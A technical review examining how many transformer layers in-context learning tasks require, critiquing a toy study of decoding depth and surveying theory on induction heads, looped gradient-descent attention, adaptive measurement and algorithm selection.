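| None | 78.3% |
| No information about position | 78.2% |
| Examples in shuffled order | 78.0% |
| No labels | 50.2% |
| Randomly permuted labels | 49.6% |
| All attention weights frozen at their random starting values | 50.4% |
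| Only the query and key matrices frozen | 49.6% |
| Inputs and labels as separate tokens | 49.4% |
| 10% of example labels flipped | 70.2% |
| 20% of example labels flipped | 53.3% |
| 40% of example labels flipped | 49.7% |

Removing position information or changing the order made no difference, as expected from a network that estimates class averages. Removing or scrambling the labels reduced accuracy to chance, so the network uses them.

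The other failures are harder to interpret. With 20% of the labels flipped, the simple estimator that averages each class would still get about 74%, but the network got 53.3%. With 10% flipped, the network averaged 70.2% with an uncertainty of 11.6 points, which suggests that some training runs succeeded and others failed. An accuracy near 50% can therefore mean that training did not find a solution that the network could have represented. This may also be true of the versions with frozen attention weights.

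The network may have failed on the version with separate tokens because it had too few layers. When the input and its label arrive in different tokens, the network first has to combine them, which takes an attention step. That leaves a two-layer network with only one layer for the rest of the task. If this caused the failure, the number of layers Task A requires depends on the prompt format as well as the shape of the boundary. But Chaudhry and Gadkari did not try the separate-token format with more layers, so the cause is unknown.

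None of these ablations changes the number of layers, and all of them concern Task A.

### Is the network just averaging similar examples' labels?

A simpler explanation of in-context classification is that the network looks for examples similar to the query and averages their labels. Statisticians call this kernel smoothing, or the Nadaraya–Watson estimator:

$$\hat{y}(x_q) = \frac{\sum_i K(x_q, x_i)\, y_i}{\sum_j K(x_q, x_j)}$$

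The kernel $K$ measures how similar an example $x_i$ is to the query $x_q$. *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression* (2026) explains that attention has the same form, with the exponential of a dot product as the kernel. So a single attention head could do this kind of averaging directly.

Chaudhry and Gadkari compared the network's output with that of a smoother that uses $K = e^{x_q\cdot x_i}$ on the raw inputs. The correlation was only about 0.33. They conclude that the network does more than smooth labels by raw similarity, and note that this kernel cannot subtract the shift in Task A.

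The comparison rules out that particular kernel, but the kernel is a weak baseline. A typical query in Task A has a length of about 13, so its dot products with two different examples often differ by 13 or more. After exponentiation, a difference of 13 makes one example's weight more than 400,000 times the other's. The smoother therefore copies the label of one or two examples, chosen mostly by the shift and by noise.

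A kernel smoother normally has an adjustable width that sets how quickly an example's weight falls with distance. *Sparse Attention as Compact Kernel Regression* (2026) shows that in attention this width corresponds to the square root of the softmax temperature, and calls the choice of width central to kernel regression. *Supervised Learning with In-Context Prediction* (2025) notes that attention can also learn which differences between inputs matter, while the classical smoother relies on geometric distance alone.

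Tuning the width can change the outcome of such a comparison. In *Softmax ≥ Linear*, Dragutinović, Saxe and Singh (2025) trained a single attention layer on a different classification task, where each point on a sphere belongs to the class of the nearest hidden prototype. Once they had fitted the kernel's width and overall scale, a kernel-weighted sum of the labels closely matched the network's predictions. The network did worse when they instead fixed the width at an arbitrary value during training. This task suits smoothing much better than Task A, because nearby points usually share a label and no common shift interferes. Still, the results show that a trained network can behave like a smoother with a learned width, which a comparison with a fixed kernel cannot test.

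The kernel explanation for language models also never depended on raw inputs. In *Explaining Emergent In-Context Learning as Kernel Regression*, Han, Wang and colleagues (2023) proposed that earlier layers turn each example into a vector that represents its meaning, and that a later attention layer averages the labels, weighted by the similarity of those vectors. They tested this on GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter language model, by having it judge whether film reviews were positive. For some heads in layers 16 to 21, averaging the example labels, weighted by the head's attention, reproduced the model's prediction in up to 89.2% of cases. That figure is for the best of many heads, and they didn't intervene on the heads, so it doesn't show that the model relies on this averaging.

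A learned version of smoothing would first subtract the estimated shift and then compare the query with the examples along the direction that separates the classes. The 0.33 correlation doesn't test that version. The ablation with frozen query and key matrices is also compatible with it, because those matrices determine which examples count as similar.

### The evidence about depth

In Task A, Chaudhry and Gadkari's logit-lens readings correlated with $\Lambda$ early in the network. In Task B, the correlation stayed near zero until the final output, where it reached 0.60.

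The output-value alignments of first-layer heads reached more than 0.7 in Task A but stayed below 0.26 in Task B. Even 0.26 is nearly three times the value expected for two random directions, so the first layer in Task B may still contribute a little to the score directly.

Chaudhry and Gadkari interpret the Task A pattern as voting, in which several first-layer heads each push the score towards one class or the other and the residual stream adds up their contributions. For Task B, they propose a sequential computation, in which the first layer computes $\|x\|^2$ and the second turns it into a decision.

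Both interpretations fit the measurements. The remaining difficulty is how much the measurements can say about depth when the network has only two layers.

### What "early" and "late" mean with two layers

For Task B, Chaudhry and Gadkari report lens readings at "Layer 0", "Layer 1" and the final output. Layer 0 is most likely the embedded input before any layer has run, and Layer 1 the state after the first layer, so the decision would become readable after the second and last layer. If the labels instead referred to the network's two layers, the reading at Layer 1 should equal the output, because the lens applies the same linear readout.

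At the input stage, the correlation must be zero in both tasks. Swapping the names of the two classes in any prompt leaves the query unchanged but flips the sign of $\Lambda$, and both versions of the prompt are equally likely. Nothing computed from the query alone can therefore correlate with $\Lambda$ across prompts. The output must encode the decision in both tasks, since both networks classify well.

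That leaves the state after the first layer as the only informative reading. The lens decodes the decision from that state in Task A but not in Task B. The decoding depths therefore differ by one layer, the largest difference a two-layer network can show.

The result does not establish how many layers either task requires. Training one-layer networks on both tasks would help answer that. If a one-layer network solved Task B, the late readout would not reflect a need for two layers. Skipping the second layer of the Task A network would instead test whether that network still depends on a layer after the decision first becomes readable.

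### Does correlation with the ratio suit Task B?

The correlation with $\Lambda$ over all prompts would be zero after the first layer even if that layer had computed $\|x\|^2$ perfectly and placed it exactly where the final readout reads from. This is because a large value favours class 1 in half of the prompts and class 0 in the other half. A zero correlation therefore doesn't show that the first layer has done little. It could have finished the nonlinear part of the task, leaving only the comparison against the two widths.

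That would fit the sequential interpretation. The lens can't confirm it, but a linear probe for $\|x\|^2$ could. One could also keep the prompt's examples fixed and vary only the query, so that a large $\|x\|^2$ always favours the same class.

A second problem affects the final reading of 0.60. Pearson correlation, the usual kind, measures how well a straight line relates two quantities, and $\Lambda_B$ takes extreme values. With $\sigma_0 = 0.5$ and $\sigma_1 = 3$, a typical point from class 1 has $\Lambda_B \approx 251$, while a typical point from class 0 has $\Lambda_B \approx -21$. A network that outputs 12 for the first point and −12 for the second would classify both correctly with near certainty, and further training would do very little to push the first output toward 251. A good network's output can therefore have a strongly curved relation to $\Lambda_B$, which lowers the correlation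 without causing any errors.

This explains how the network's accuracy can be within a point of the oracle's while its correlation is only 0.60. It also means that the same cut-off can't be used for both tasks. With a correlation cut-off of 0.7, the decision in Task B would never count as readable, even at the output.

Rank correlation avoids the problem of curvature because it compares only the order of the values. Chaudhry and Gadkari also report rank correlation, and it is near zero before the output in Task B, so the curved relation does not explain the late readout. But rank correlation doesn't help with the changing sign of $\|x\|^2$, so the near-zero value after the first layer remains ambiguous.

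### One network or two?

Chaudhry and Gadkari list separate training accuracies for the two tasks and don't describe training on a mixture of them, so their claim about circuit depth is almost certainly based on two networks, one for each task.

The head alignments also suggest that the two tasks used networks with different weights. For a given input token direction, a head's alignment depends only on the network's weights, so the same head couldn't have an alignment above 0.7 for Task A and below 0.26 for Task B.

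On this reading, the experiment shows what training produces for each task, not that a model adapts how many layers it uses. The contrast could also partly reflect chance differences between training runs, since the appendix mentions three random seeds only for the accuracy results.

A single network can perform many tasks without changing its weights. *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* (Kumano, 2026) proves this for a family of Gaussian classification problems that differ by a random rotation. Given enough layers, one simplified transformer with fixed weights approaches the best possible accuracy on every task in the family as the number of examples grows. One layer is enough when the noise is the same in every direction. Task A without its shift belongs to this family. But the theorem requires the same number of layers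 for all tasks in a family and doesn't cover classes that differ only in width, so it doesn't establish what one network would do with both of Chaudhry and Gadkari's tasks.

One could test this by training a single network on a random mixture of Task A and Task B prompts, with no marker identifying the task. The network would have to infer from the examples whether the classes differ in centre or in width. If its decision still became readable a layer earlier on Task A prompts, that would be evidence that it adapts the number of layers it uses to the task. The decision might instead come later on both tasks, because the network would first have to identify the task. These outcomes would be much easier to distinguish in a network with more than two layers.

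In their abstract, Chaudhry and Gadkari write only that the model "appears to adapt the point at which decisions become linearly decodable". This is a narrower claim than the statement about circuit depth because it describes decoding depth, although "adapt" still suggests a single network when they studied two. They also acknowledge that they worked at toy scale. Without interventions, we don't know which layers the answers causally depend on, even in these small networks.

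## Why would one task need more layers than another?

Chaudhry and Gadkari's experiment doesn't establish whether a curved boundary requires more layers than a flat one. For other tasks, theorists have proved minimum numbers of layers, and their proofs suggest several reasons a task may need depth. One computation may need the result of another, or the network may be able to reach an answer only through repeated corrections. Prompts may also differ in ways that no fixed shortcut covers, or the network may have to process one part of the evidence to determine which part to use next.

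### Steps that need the result of an earlier step

An induction circuit completes "A B … A" with B by searching for the position that holds a copy of the A just before it. Before the first layer, B's position has no information about that A, so a one-layer network can't do this search. It can only gather information about the whole prompt and use its feedforward block to compute the answer.

*One-layer transformers fail to solve the induction heads task* proves that solving the task with one layer takes a large network. The proof treats the network as a conversation between two people. Suppose Anna knows the n tokens that could be the answer, each of them 0 or 1, and Ben knows the rest of the prompt, which determines the right one. Each head in a one-layer network outputs a weighted average of vectors that depend on one token each, so Anna can reduce her part of every average to a few numbers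 and send them to Ben, who finishes the calculation. But Ben might need any of the n answers, so a message much shorter than n bits can't always be enough. The heads must therefore carry about n bits in total, which means the network's size must grow in proportion to the length of the prompt.

A two-layer network can do the task with a fixed number of heads and a fixed width. Its numerical precision has to grow, but only with the logarithm of n, which is about 20 for a million tokens. *The Transformer Cookbook* (2025) notes that a single layer of fixed size also can't check whether brackets are properly nested.

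A task with a longer chain of lookups may need more layers, but not necessarily one per lookup. In k-hop induction, the token found by one search becomes the search term for the next, k times in a row. *Sample-Efficient In-Context Adaptation via Sleep* (Lee, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that this appears to require at least log k attention steps in sequence. The number is logarithmic because one attention step can join two chains of equal length into one twice as long, so eight hops take about three steps.

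Required depth also depends on the kind of transformer. In a higher-order induction task, the network has to match the last k tokens instead of one. *Transformers on Markov Data* (2024) proves, under an additional assumption, that a two-layer transformer with one head per layer and no feedforward blocks can't do this when k is 4 or more. *What One Cannot, Two Can* (2025) proves that a two-layer transformer can do it for any k. The results are compatible because the first covers only networks without feedforward blocks and relies on the additional assumption.

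A network may also have to work out which earlier token to use. In *Selective Induction Heads* (2025), the next token depends on a token one, two or three places back, and the network has to infer the distance from the sequence. In training experiments, two-layer networks failed with every tested combination of one or three heads per layer, while three-layer networks succeeded. The three-layer networks' attention patterns suggested that the first layer extracted the probability of each transition, the second combined these probabilities for each distance, and the third copied from the chosen distance.

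Chen and Zou (2024), in *What Can Transformer Learn with Varying Depth?*, designed four tasks of rising difficulty for transformers without feedforward blocks:

| Task | Example | Attention layers that suffice | Evidence that fewer layers fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memorise labelled sequences | Each stored sequence has its own label | 1 | Not applicable |
| Look up an answer in the prompt | "A=1 B=2 A=" gives 1 | 2 | Proof |
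| Recognise a pattern | AAB and CCD share a label, and ABB has another | 2 | Proof |
| Look up an answer by pattern | A new sequence takes the answer of the example with the same pattern | 3 | Proof for one layer, training experiments for two |

A small case shows why one layer fails at the lookup task. In Chen and Zou's networks, attention weights don't have to sum to one, and every prompt ends with the same "=" token. In a one-layer network, each earlier token therefore adds a fixed amount to the lead of "1" over "2", whatever the other tokens are. Now compare two pairs of prompts:

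- "A=1 B=2 A=" and "A=2 B=1 B=", where the answer is 1 both times
- "A=2 B=1 A=" and "A=1 B=2 B=", where the answer is 2 both times

The two pairs of prompts contain the same tokens at the same positions overall, so the leads in each pair must add up to the same total. But that total should be positive for the first pair and negative for the second, so at least one of the four answers is wrong, and adding heads doesn't help. The same argument works for patterns, with AA and BB as one pair and AB and BA as the other.

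A feedforward block after the attention step would remove this obstacle because the block can respond to combinations of tokens. Size would then be the only limit on a one-layer network, as in the induction task.

In Chen and Zou's two-layer solution, the first layer joins each question to its answer and the second finds the matching question. Looking up an answer by pattern adds an earlier step, in which the network reduces each sequence to its pattern. Chen and Zou also suggest that a chain of three lookups could use six layers, two for each lookup. Six layers would be enough, but fewer might work, based on the logarithmic estimate for k-hop induction.

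This mechanism might also explain the late readout in Chaudhry and Gadkari's Task B, where the two classes differ only in spread. The network has to estimate the average squared length of each class's examples. If the first layer's feedforward block computes the squares, attention can't average them until the second layer. Task A needs only averages of the points themselves. However, none of these theorems covers Task B, and because softmax attention is also nonlinear, a single layer might solve it another way.

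### Answers that improve step by step

Some answers come from repeating one operation. Suppose a prompt contains pairs $(x_i, y_i)$ with $y_i = w\cdot x_i$ for a hidden vector $w$, followed by a query $x_q$. Gradient descent starts from the guess $w_0 = 0$ and repeatedly reduces the squared error on the examples:

$$w_{t+1} = w_t + \eta\sum_i r_i x_i, \qquad r_i = y_i - w_t\cdot x_i$$

Here $\eta$ is the step size, and $r_i$ is the residual, the part of $y_i$ that the current guess doesn't explain. A transformer can carry out these steps without storing $w_t$. When the guess changes, the residual of example $j$ changes to

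$$r_j - \eta\sum_i r_i\,(x_i\cdot x_j)$$

This is an attention step. Token $j$ collects the residuals of all the examples, weighted by the dot products $x_i\cdot x_j$. The attention is linear, meaning it uses the dot products directly, without a softmax. The query token starts with 0 in place of a label and goes through the same update. After $t$ layers it holds $-w_t\cdot x_q$, the prediction with its sign flipped. Gatmiry, Saunshi and colleagues (2024), in *On the Role of Depth and Looping for In-Context Learning*, credit this construction to von Oswald and colleagues.

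The number of layers needed depends on how the inputs are spread. Let $S = \sum_i x_i x_i^\top$, and let $\eta$ be the step size. In a direction where $S$ stretches vectors by a factor $\lambda$, each layer multiplies the error by $1-\eta\lambda$. Suppose $\lambda$ ranges from 1 to $\kappa$. With $\eta = 1/\kappa$, the error at $\lambda = \kappa$ disappears after one layer, while the slowest error, at $\lambda = 1$, is multiplied by $1 - 1/\kappa$ per layer. This slowest error falls below 1% of its initial size after 7 layers when $\kappa = 2$, and after 44 layers when $\kappa = 10$.

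Better algorithms need fewer steps. Chebyshev iteration uses a different step size in each layer, chosen so that the steps together keep the error small over the whole range of $\lambda$. Newton's method builds up an approximate inverse of $S$ and squares the remaining error factor at every step. The number of steps needed to bring the largest error down to 1% is:

| $\kappa$ | Gradient descent | Chebyshev iteration | Newton's method |
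|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7 | 4 | 3 |
| 10 | 44 | 9 | 6 |
| 100 | 459 | 27 | 9 |

Each step takes one layer, although the Newton construction that Gatmiry and colleagues cite also needs eight more attention layers. That construction also requires layers that can change the inputs $x_i$, whereas the other two methods change only the labels.

Gatmiry and colleagues prove that, whatever the weights, the number of layers must grow at least as fast as $\sqrt{\kappa}$ if the layers change only the labels, and at least as fast as $\log\kappa$ without that restriction. Chebyshev iteration achieves the first rate, and Newton's method achieves the second.

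The proof uses the fact that multiplying every $x_i$ and $y_i$ by the same number leaves $w$, and therefore the correct prediction, unchanged. A linear attention network's output is a polynomial in the prompt's numbers, and the number of layers limits its degree. The output is zero when all the examples are zero, and a polynomial of low degree can't rise from zero to the right value and then stay there over a wide range of scales. If the layers change only the labels, the degree grows in proportion to depth. If they change more than the labels, each layer can triple the degree, so far fewer layers may be enough.

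These limits apply to a single network that must handle every prompt in the range, even though each prompt may be easy on its own. In one experiment, Gatmiry and colleagues trained networks on prompts with 20 examples in 10 dimensions, where $\lambda$ was the same in every direction but varied from prompt to prompt between 1 and $\kappa$. A single layer with the right step size could have solved any one of these prompts. But as $\kappa$ rose from 2 to 4 to 8, the networks needed more layers to reach a low error, because each network had to handle a wider range of prompts.

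Giving each layer its own step size can make a network fail on prompts unlike those it was trained on. A two-layer network trained on prompts where $\lambda$ is either 1 or 10 can solve both kinds perfectly with step sizes of 1 and 0.1, because each layer removes the whole error for one of them. On a prompt with $\lambda = 5$, however, the first layer multiplies the error by $1 - 5 = -4$ and the second by $1 - 0.5 = 0.5$, so the error doubles in size. A looped network that repeats the step size 0.1 needs 44 layers to bring the error below 1% of its starting size when $\lambda = 1$, but it never enlarges the error for any $\lambda$ from 1 to 10.

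Gatmiry and colleagues prove a general version of this. A network with separate weights in each layer can fit its training distribution perfectly and still make large errors on a test distribution whose difference from the training distribution is exponentially small in the number of layers. Looped networks avoid these errors if training includes enough prompts near the top of the range. In experiments, the looped networks were also more robust, especially when the training prompts covered only a few values of $\lambda$.

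They also prove that the average error can fall from layer to layer for every possible $S$ only if all layers share the same weights. In the two-layer example, the first layer quadruples the size of the error at $\lambda = 5$. A readout from an intermediate layer can therefore be worse than one from the layer before, even in a network that works well on its training data. This complicates any measurement of decoding depth.

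Extra sequential computation also helps real language models learn from their prompts. Lee and colleagues trained models of up to 1.2 billion parameters that periodically make additional passes over the latest stretch of text to refine what they have stored about it. On unfamiliar code, models with two passes in total needed 2.10 times less preceding text than an ordinary model to reach the same error, and models with four passes needed 2.39 times less. But training took roughly two and four times as much computation, and the models did worse than the ordinary one on the first stretch of text. The results don't show whether the extra passes carry out anything like gradient descent.

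### Prompts that vary in ways the weights can't anticipate

If every prompt has the same $S$, a network can learn it during training and solve the problem in one step. Bordelon, Letey and Pehlevan (2025), in *Theory of Scaling Laws for In-Context Regression*, work out when this is possible. They study looped linear attention networks that perform gradient descent on regression problems, with a trained matrix $\Gamma$ that can stretch or shrink each step differently in different directions. When the prompt contains unlimited examples, $L$ layers multiply the initial error by

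$$\left(I - \tfrac{1}{L}\Gamma\Sigma\right)^L$$

where $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the inputs. It has the same role as $S$ but is averaged over the examples. They compare three settings:

- **Isotropic:** the inputs vary equally in all directions.
- **Fixed and structured:** the inputs vary more in some directions than in others, in the same way in every prompt.
- **Randomly rotated and structured:** the amounts of variation stay the same, but their directions change from prompt to prompt.

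With unlimited examples, one layer is enough in the isotropic and fixed settings because the network can set $\Gamma = \Sigma^{-1}$, which makes the remaining error zero. In the rotated setting, no single $\Gamma$ is the inverse of every $\Sigma$. Bordelon and colleagues prove that training in this setting leads to a step of equal size in all directions, so the network has to reduce the error over many layers.

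For example, suppose inputs have two dimensions, with variance 4 horizontally and 1 vertically. A layer that multiplies the step by 1/4 horizontally and by 1 vertically removes the whole error. If the variances are swapped in the next prompt, the same layer leaves 75% of the error in one direction and triples it in the other. When both kinds of prompt occur, a network that uses the same step size everywhere minimizes its worst-case error with a step of 0.4, which leaves 60% of the error in each direction. Ten layers with that step reduce the error to 0.6% of its original size.

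The one-layer solution for fixed covariances is brittle for the same reason. When Bordelon and colleagues trained on one covariance and tested on increasingly rotated versions of it, the error increased at every depth they tried. A network trained on varied prompts needs more layers, but it learns a method that works for all of those prompts.

Depth also helps in the isotropic and fixed settings when the prompt is short. Let $\alpha$ be the number of examples divided by the number of dimensions. In the isotropic setting without noise, one layer leaves a fraction $1/(1+\alpha)$ of the squared error, while a very deep network leaves $1-\alpha$ when $\alpha$ is below 1 and none otherwise. With as many examples as dimensions, one layer therefore leaves half the error and a very deep network leaves none. (The paper prints the one-layer result as $1/(1+\alpha)^2$, which doesn't follow from its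 own formula.) The reason is again variation between prompts. A small sample by chance covers some directions better than others, and these directions differ from prompt to prompt even though the underlying distribution stays the same.

In the rotated setting, Bordelon and colleagues also study inputs whose variances follow a power law, with a few large ones and a long tail of small ones. The error due to limited depth then falls as $L^{-\beta}$, where $\beta$ depends on how much of the answer lies in the tail. If $\beta = 1$, halving that error takes twice as many layers. Once depth is the bottleneck, making the network wider no longer reduces the error. Depth also improved performance in their experiments with ordinary softmax attention, but every problem was a linear regression.

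### Measurements that depend on earlier measurements

A deep network may outperform a shallow one because its additional layers let it extract more information from the prompt. *When Does Depth Matter For In-Context Learning?* (Raj and Reddy, 2026) controls for this with a fixed communication budget. Each layer can pool only $d$ numbers from the examples in the prompt, so $L$ layers collect $M = dL$ numbers in total. With $M$ fixed, the paper can compare a network that collects all $M$ numbers in one layer with a network that collects one number in each of $M$ layers.

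The numbers collected at layer $\ell$ are an average over the $N$ examples $z_i$:

$$\varphi_\ell = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\lambda_\ell(z_i, \Phi_{\ell-1})$$

The function $\lambda_\ell$ determines what the layer measures. (It is unrelated to the stretching factor $\lambda$ in the regression problems above.) $\Phi_{\ell-1}$ is the list of all numbers from earlier layers, so what the layer measures can depend on those numbers. Raj and Reddy call this list the function vector, a term from language model research for an internal summary of the task.

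The function vector is a state variable, which means that it contains everything the network needs for choosing the next measurement. The network doesn't need a separate record of what it measured before, because the earlier entries in the list determined those choices too. The best strategy satisfies a Bellman equation, the standard tool for planning a sequence of decisions:

$$V_\ell(\Phi_\ell) = \min_{\lambda}\ \mathbb{E}\left[V_{\ell+1}(\Phi_\ell \oplus \varphi)\right]$$

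$V_\ell(\Phi_\ell)$ is the lowest expected prediction error that the network can still achieve, given the list so far. $\oplus$ means adding the new result $\varphi$ to the list, and the expectation is over the results that a measurement might produce. One solves the equation backwards, starting with the best final measurement for every possible list. Depth is useful only if the best next measurement depends on the results so far, because otherwise a single layer can take all the measurements at once.

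Raj and Reddy apply this to linear regression with a hidden vector $\theta$. In the kind of measurement they allow, each layer reads $\theta$ with some noise, along directions that can be chosen for that layer. The prior, which is the distribution $\theta$ is drawn from, determines whether that choice should depend on earlier results.

#### Gaussian priors

With a Gaussian prior, how much a measurement reduces the uncertainty about $\theta$ depends on the direction measured but not on the result. The $M$ best directions, those in which $\theta$ varies most, can therefore be chosen before any measurement is made, so one layer that takes $M$ measurements does exactly as well as $M$ layers that take one each.

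#### Tree-shaped priors

Now suppose that $\theta$ encodes a path through a binary tree with three levels of branching. The tree has 1 + 2 + 4 = 7 branching points, and $\theta$ has one coordinate for each. A path passes through three of these points. The coordinate for each of the three is negative if the path turns left there and positive if it turns right, with a smaller magnitude further down the tree. The other four coordinates are zero.

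An adaptive strategy measures the top coordinate, follows the branch that its sign indicates, and measures the next coordinate on the path. It needs three measurements, while reading every coordinate separately takes seven. Without noise, however, a fixed strategy also needs only three. It can add up the coordinates at each level and recover the path from the three sums, because only one coordinate per level is nonzero. A single sum is enough if it weights the levels differently.

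The adaptive strategy has an advantage because the measurements are noisy. Suppose the coordinates on the path have sizes 0.76, 0.53 and 0.38, and each measurement has noise with a standard deviation of 0.2. If the adaptive strategy has followed the right branches so far, it measures the third turn at its full strength of 0.38 and gets the sign wrong about 3% of the time. A fixed strategy that spreads its measurement evenly over the four third-level points picks up only half the signal, 0.19, with the same noise, and gets the sign wrong about 17% of the time. To measure every possible turn at full strength, a fixed strategy would have to measure all seven coordinates.

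Raj and Reddy's main test uses a tree with eight levels and 255 coordinates. They estimate that noise stops the fixed strategy based on sums after about 2.8 levels and the adaptive strategy after about 5.6. They couldn't compute the best fixed strategy exactly, so they searched for it numerically among a restricted set of directions.

#### Trained networks

Raj and Reddy then trained three linear attention networks with the same communication budget:

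- **Model A** has $M$ layers, each of which collects one number, with feedforward blocks in between.
- **Model B** has one layer that collects $M$ numbers, also with feedforward blocks.
- **Model C** has one layer that collects $M$ numbers and no feedforward blocks.

With a Gaussian prior, all three had about the same error, as the theory predicts. With the tree-shaped prior, Model B's error matched that of the best fixed strategy found, and Model A's was lower. Model A's error was still higher than the adaptive strategy's, and neither longer prompts nor larger feedforward networks closed the gap.

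Model A has more feedforward blocks than Model B, so the budget equalises what the networks can read from the prompt but not how much they can compute. Still, Model B already did about as well as the best known fixed strategy, which suggests that more computation after its single round of measurement would have helped little.

An intervention gives more direct evidence that Model A adapts. In this network, matrices called keys determine what each layer measures. Raj and Reddy recorded the keys while an eight-layer Model A processed a prompt from one path. They then inserted these keys, from a chosen layer onward, into a run on a prompt from another path. The error rose sharply when the paths separated near the top of the tree and the insertion started in an early layer. It barely changed when the paths separated only near the bottom or the insertion started late. The insertion would make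 little difference if the network always took the same measurements, so what the later layers measure depends on the earlier layers' results.

Depth also helped more conventional networks with linear or softmax attention, although their errors were higher. Raj and Reddy successfully repeated the key-patching test on the linear version. They point out that the same budget doesn't apply to softmax attention, because each head can retrieve a different summary for each query.

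The budget in these experiments is very small. By Raj and Reddy's accounting, a linear attention head can pool as many numbers as the product of its key and value dimensions. A head with 128 key dimensions and 128 value dimensions could pool 16,384 numbers, enough to read all 255 coordinates of their tree at once. A larger network would benefit from adaptive measurement only if the range of possible tasks were too large for one layer to cover.

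### Required depth and spare layers

A task's decoding depth can't be less than its required depth. Suppose no two-layer network of a certain kind and size can solve a task. The first two layers of a deeper network, combined with its final readout, form a two-layer network. If that network is of the same kind and size, it can't be right on every prompt.

A task sets no corresponding maximum number of layers, because a network with more layers than it needs can spread the work over all of them. In Bordelon and colleagues' isotropic setting with unlimited examples, one layer is enough, and a one-layer network reaches 1% error when that layer removes 99% of the initial error. A four-layer looped network takes the same step in every layer, so it reaches 1% when each layer removes 68% of the error it receives. All four layers then contribute, leaving 32% of the error after the first, 10% after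 the second, 3% after the third and 1% after the fourth. The first layer would remove all of the error only in the limit of endless training.

This doesn't require layers to share weights. In the rotated setting without noise, Bordelon and colleagues show that layers with separate weights take equal steps throughout training if they start out equal. Spare layers can also make training easier. Chen and Zou found that a four-layer network learned faster than a three-layer one to look up answers by pattern, though three layers are enough for the task.

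Other networks do leave layers nearly idle on easy prompts. For example, the looped network with a step size of 0.1 brings the error below 1% after one layer if $\lambda = 10$, after 7 if $\lambda = 5$, and after 44 if $\lambda = 1$. Each update is proportional to the remaining residuals, so once these are small, the later layers add almost nothing. Gatmiry and colleagues prove that the prediction is then already accurate, so one could stop the network at that point, which would be adaptive depth use.

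The lower bounds allow a trained model either to spread an easy task over all its layers or to finish it early. Which it does depends on the solution that training found, so finding out requires measuring the model.

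## Does in-context learning run on one algorithm or several?

Chaudhry and Gadkari conclude from their experiment that in-context learning has no universal algorithm and that circuit depth adapts to the task. Neither conclusion follows from the other, because an algorithm is a procedure for getting from the prompt to the answer, while depth is the number of layers the procedure takes up.

### Algorithm and depth can vary independently

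A network can run one algorithm for more steps on a harder problem. In the regression problems of the previous section, gradient descent needed 7 layers to reduce the largest error to 1% when the inputs were spread fairly evenly over all directions ($\kappa = 2$), and 44 layers when they were spread less evenly ($\kappa = 10$).

Two algorithms can also use the same layers. Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, trained two-layer transformers on sequences from Markov chains, in which the probabilities for the next state depend only on the current state. Some of their networks used an induction head to look up what had followed earlier occurrences of the current state. Others identified which training chain had produced the sequence and used that chain's probabilities, stored in the network's weights. Both methods take two layers,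 while a cruder method that predicts from how often each state has occurred takes only one.

| | Same number of layers | Different numbers of layers |
|---|---|---|
| **One algorithm** | An induction head completes "cat dog … cat" and "seven four … seven" | Gradient descent takes 7 layers on one regression problem and 44 on another |
| **Two algorithms** | Looking up what followed the current state takes two layers, and so does identifying the chain | Counting states takes one layer, and looking up what followed the current state takes two |

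So both of Chaudhry and Gadkari's tasks could use the same algorithm even though the readout comes later in Task B. Equally early readouts would not have shown that the algorithms were the same.

### Regression methods that change with size and noise

Early evidence for several algorithms came from Akyürek, Schuurmans and colleagues (2022), in *What Learning Algorithm Is In-Context Learning?* They trained transformers on prompts of 40 input–label pairs, with a new hidden linear rule in each prompt, and compared their predictions with those of textbook methods. A 16-layer network almost exactly matched least squares, which picks the weights with the smallest squared error on the examples.

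Smaller networks matched other methods better. Networks with one layer came closest to a single step of gradient descent, though the match was poor. Those with two to four layers came closest to ridge regression, which also shrinks the estimated weights towards zero, and those with eight or more to least squares. The best match also changed with noise in the labels. It was ridge regression with the weights

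$$\hat{w} = (X^\top X + \rho I)^{-1} X^\top y, \qquad \rho = \sigma^2/\tau^2$$

where $X$ contains the inputs and $y$ the labels, $\rho$ is the strength of the shrinkage, $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the noise and $\tau^2$ the variance of the hidden weights. In one dimension, with $X^\top X = 4$ and $X^\top y = 8$, the estimate is 2 without noise and 1 if $\rho = 4$.

These shifts occurred between separately trained networks, so they don't show one network switching methods. The methods also may not be different algorithms. Least squares is ridge regression with $\rho = 0$. Gradient descent that starts from zero and stops early behaves much like ridge regression, because both shrink the estimate most in the directions the examples cover least. If it continues long enough, it reaches least squares. The three regimes could therefore be one iterative method that runs for one step, a few steps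 or many.

Comparing predictions can't settle this. Akyürek and colleagues also trained probes, which recovered $X^\top y$ at around layer 7 and the estimated weights at around layer 12. That order fits both gradient descent and a direct calculation of the ridge formula. They did not intervene on the activations, so we don't know whether the network used either quantity.

### Choosing an algorithm from the prompt

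*Transformers as Statisticians*, by Bai, Chen and colleagues, proves that a single network can contain several algorithms and select between them. The proof constructs the weights for two selection mechanisms.

With *post-ICL validation*, the network splits the prompt's examples into two parts. It runs several methods on one part, measures their errors on the other, and uses a method whose error is close to the smallest. If the candidates are ridge regressions with different amounts of shrinkage, adding candidates requires more heads but not more layers. Because the candidates run side by side, the network could select different methods for different prompts and still use the same number of layers for each.

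With *pre-ICL testing*, the network checks a property of the prompt before choosing an algorithm. For example, one attention layer with six heads can check whether all the labels are 0 or 1. If they are, the network applies logistic regression, a standard method for two-class problems. If the labels vary continuously, it applies least squares.

Bai and colleagues also trained 12-layer transformers on mixed prompts that did not identify the task or the noise level. One network trained on both regression and classification came close to the best standard method on each, while networks trained on only one task did worse on the other. Another network did nearly as well as possible at two different noise levels.

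A single trained network can therefore adapt its predictions to the kind of problem, but these experiments measured only performance, so they don't show that the network selects between separate algorithms. With several possible noise levels, the best prediction is a weighted average of ridge regressions, with weights that depend on the prompt. A network that computed this average would do at least as well as one that chose a single ridge regression for each prompt.

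### Four strategies for predicting a sequence

In *Competition Dynamics Shape Algorithmic Phases of In-Context Learning* (2024), Park, Lubana and colleagues trained two-layer transformers on sequences from a fixed set of 4 to 2,048 Markov chains. They explain the networks' predictions with four strategies. Two are retrieval strategies, which estimate which training chains could have produced the sequence and average their transition probabilities. The other two are inference strategies, which use only the sequence itself. Each type has one version that uses unigrams (how often each state occurs) and one that uses bigrams (which state follows which).

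Suppose a network was trained on two chains with states A and B. The "switching" chain changes state with probability 0.9 at each step, and the "sticky" chain with probability 0.1. The prompt is A B A B A.

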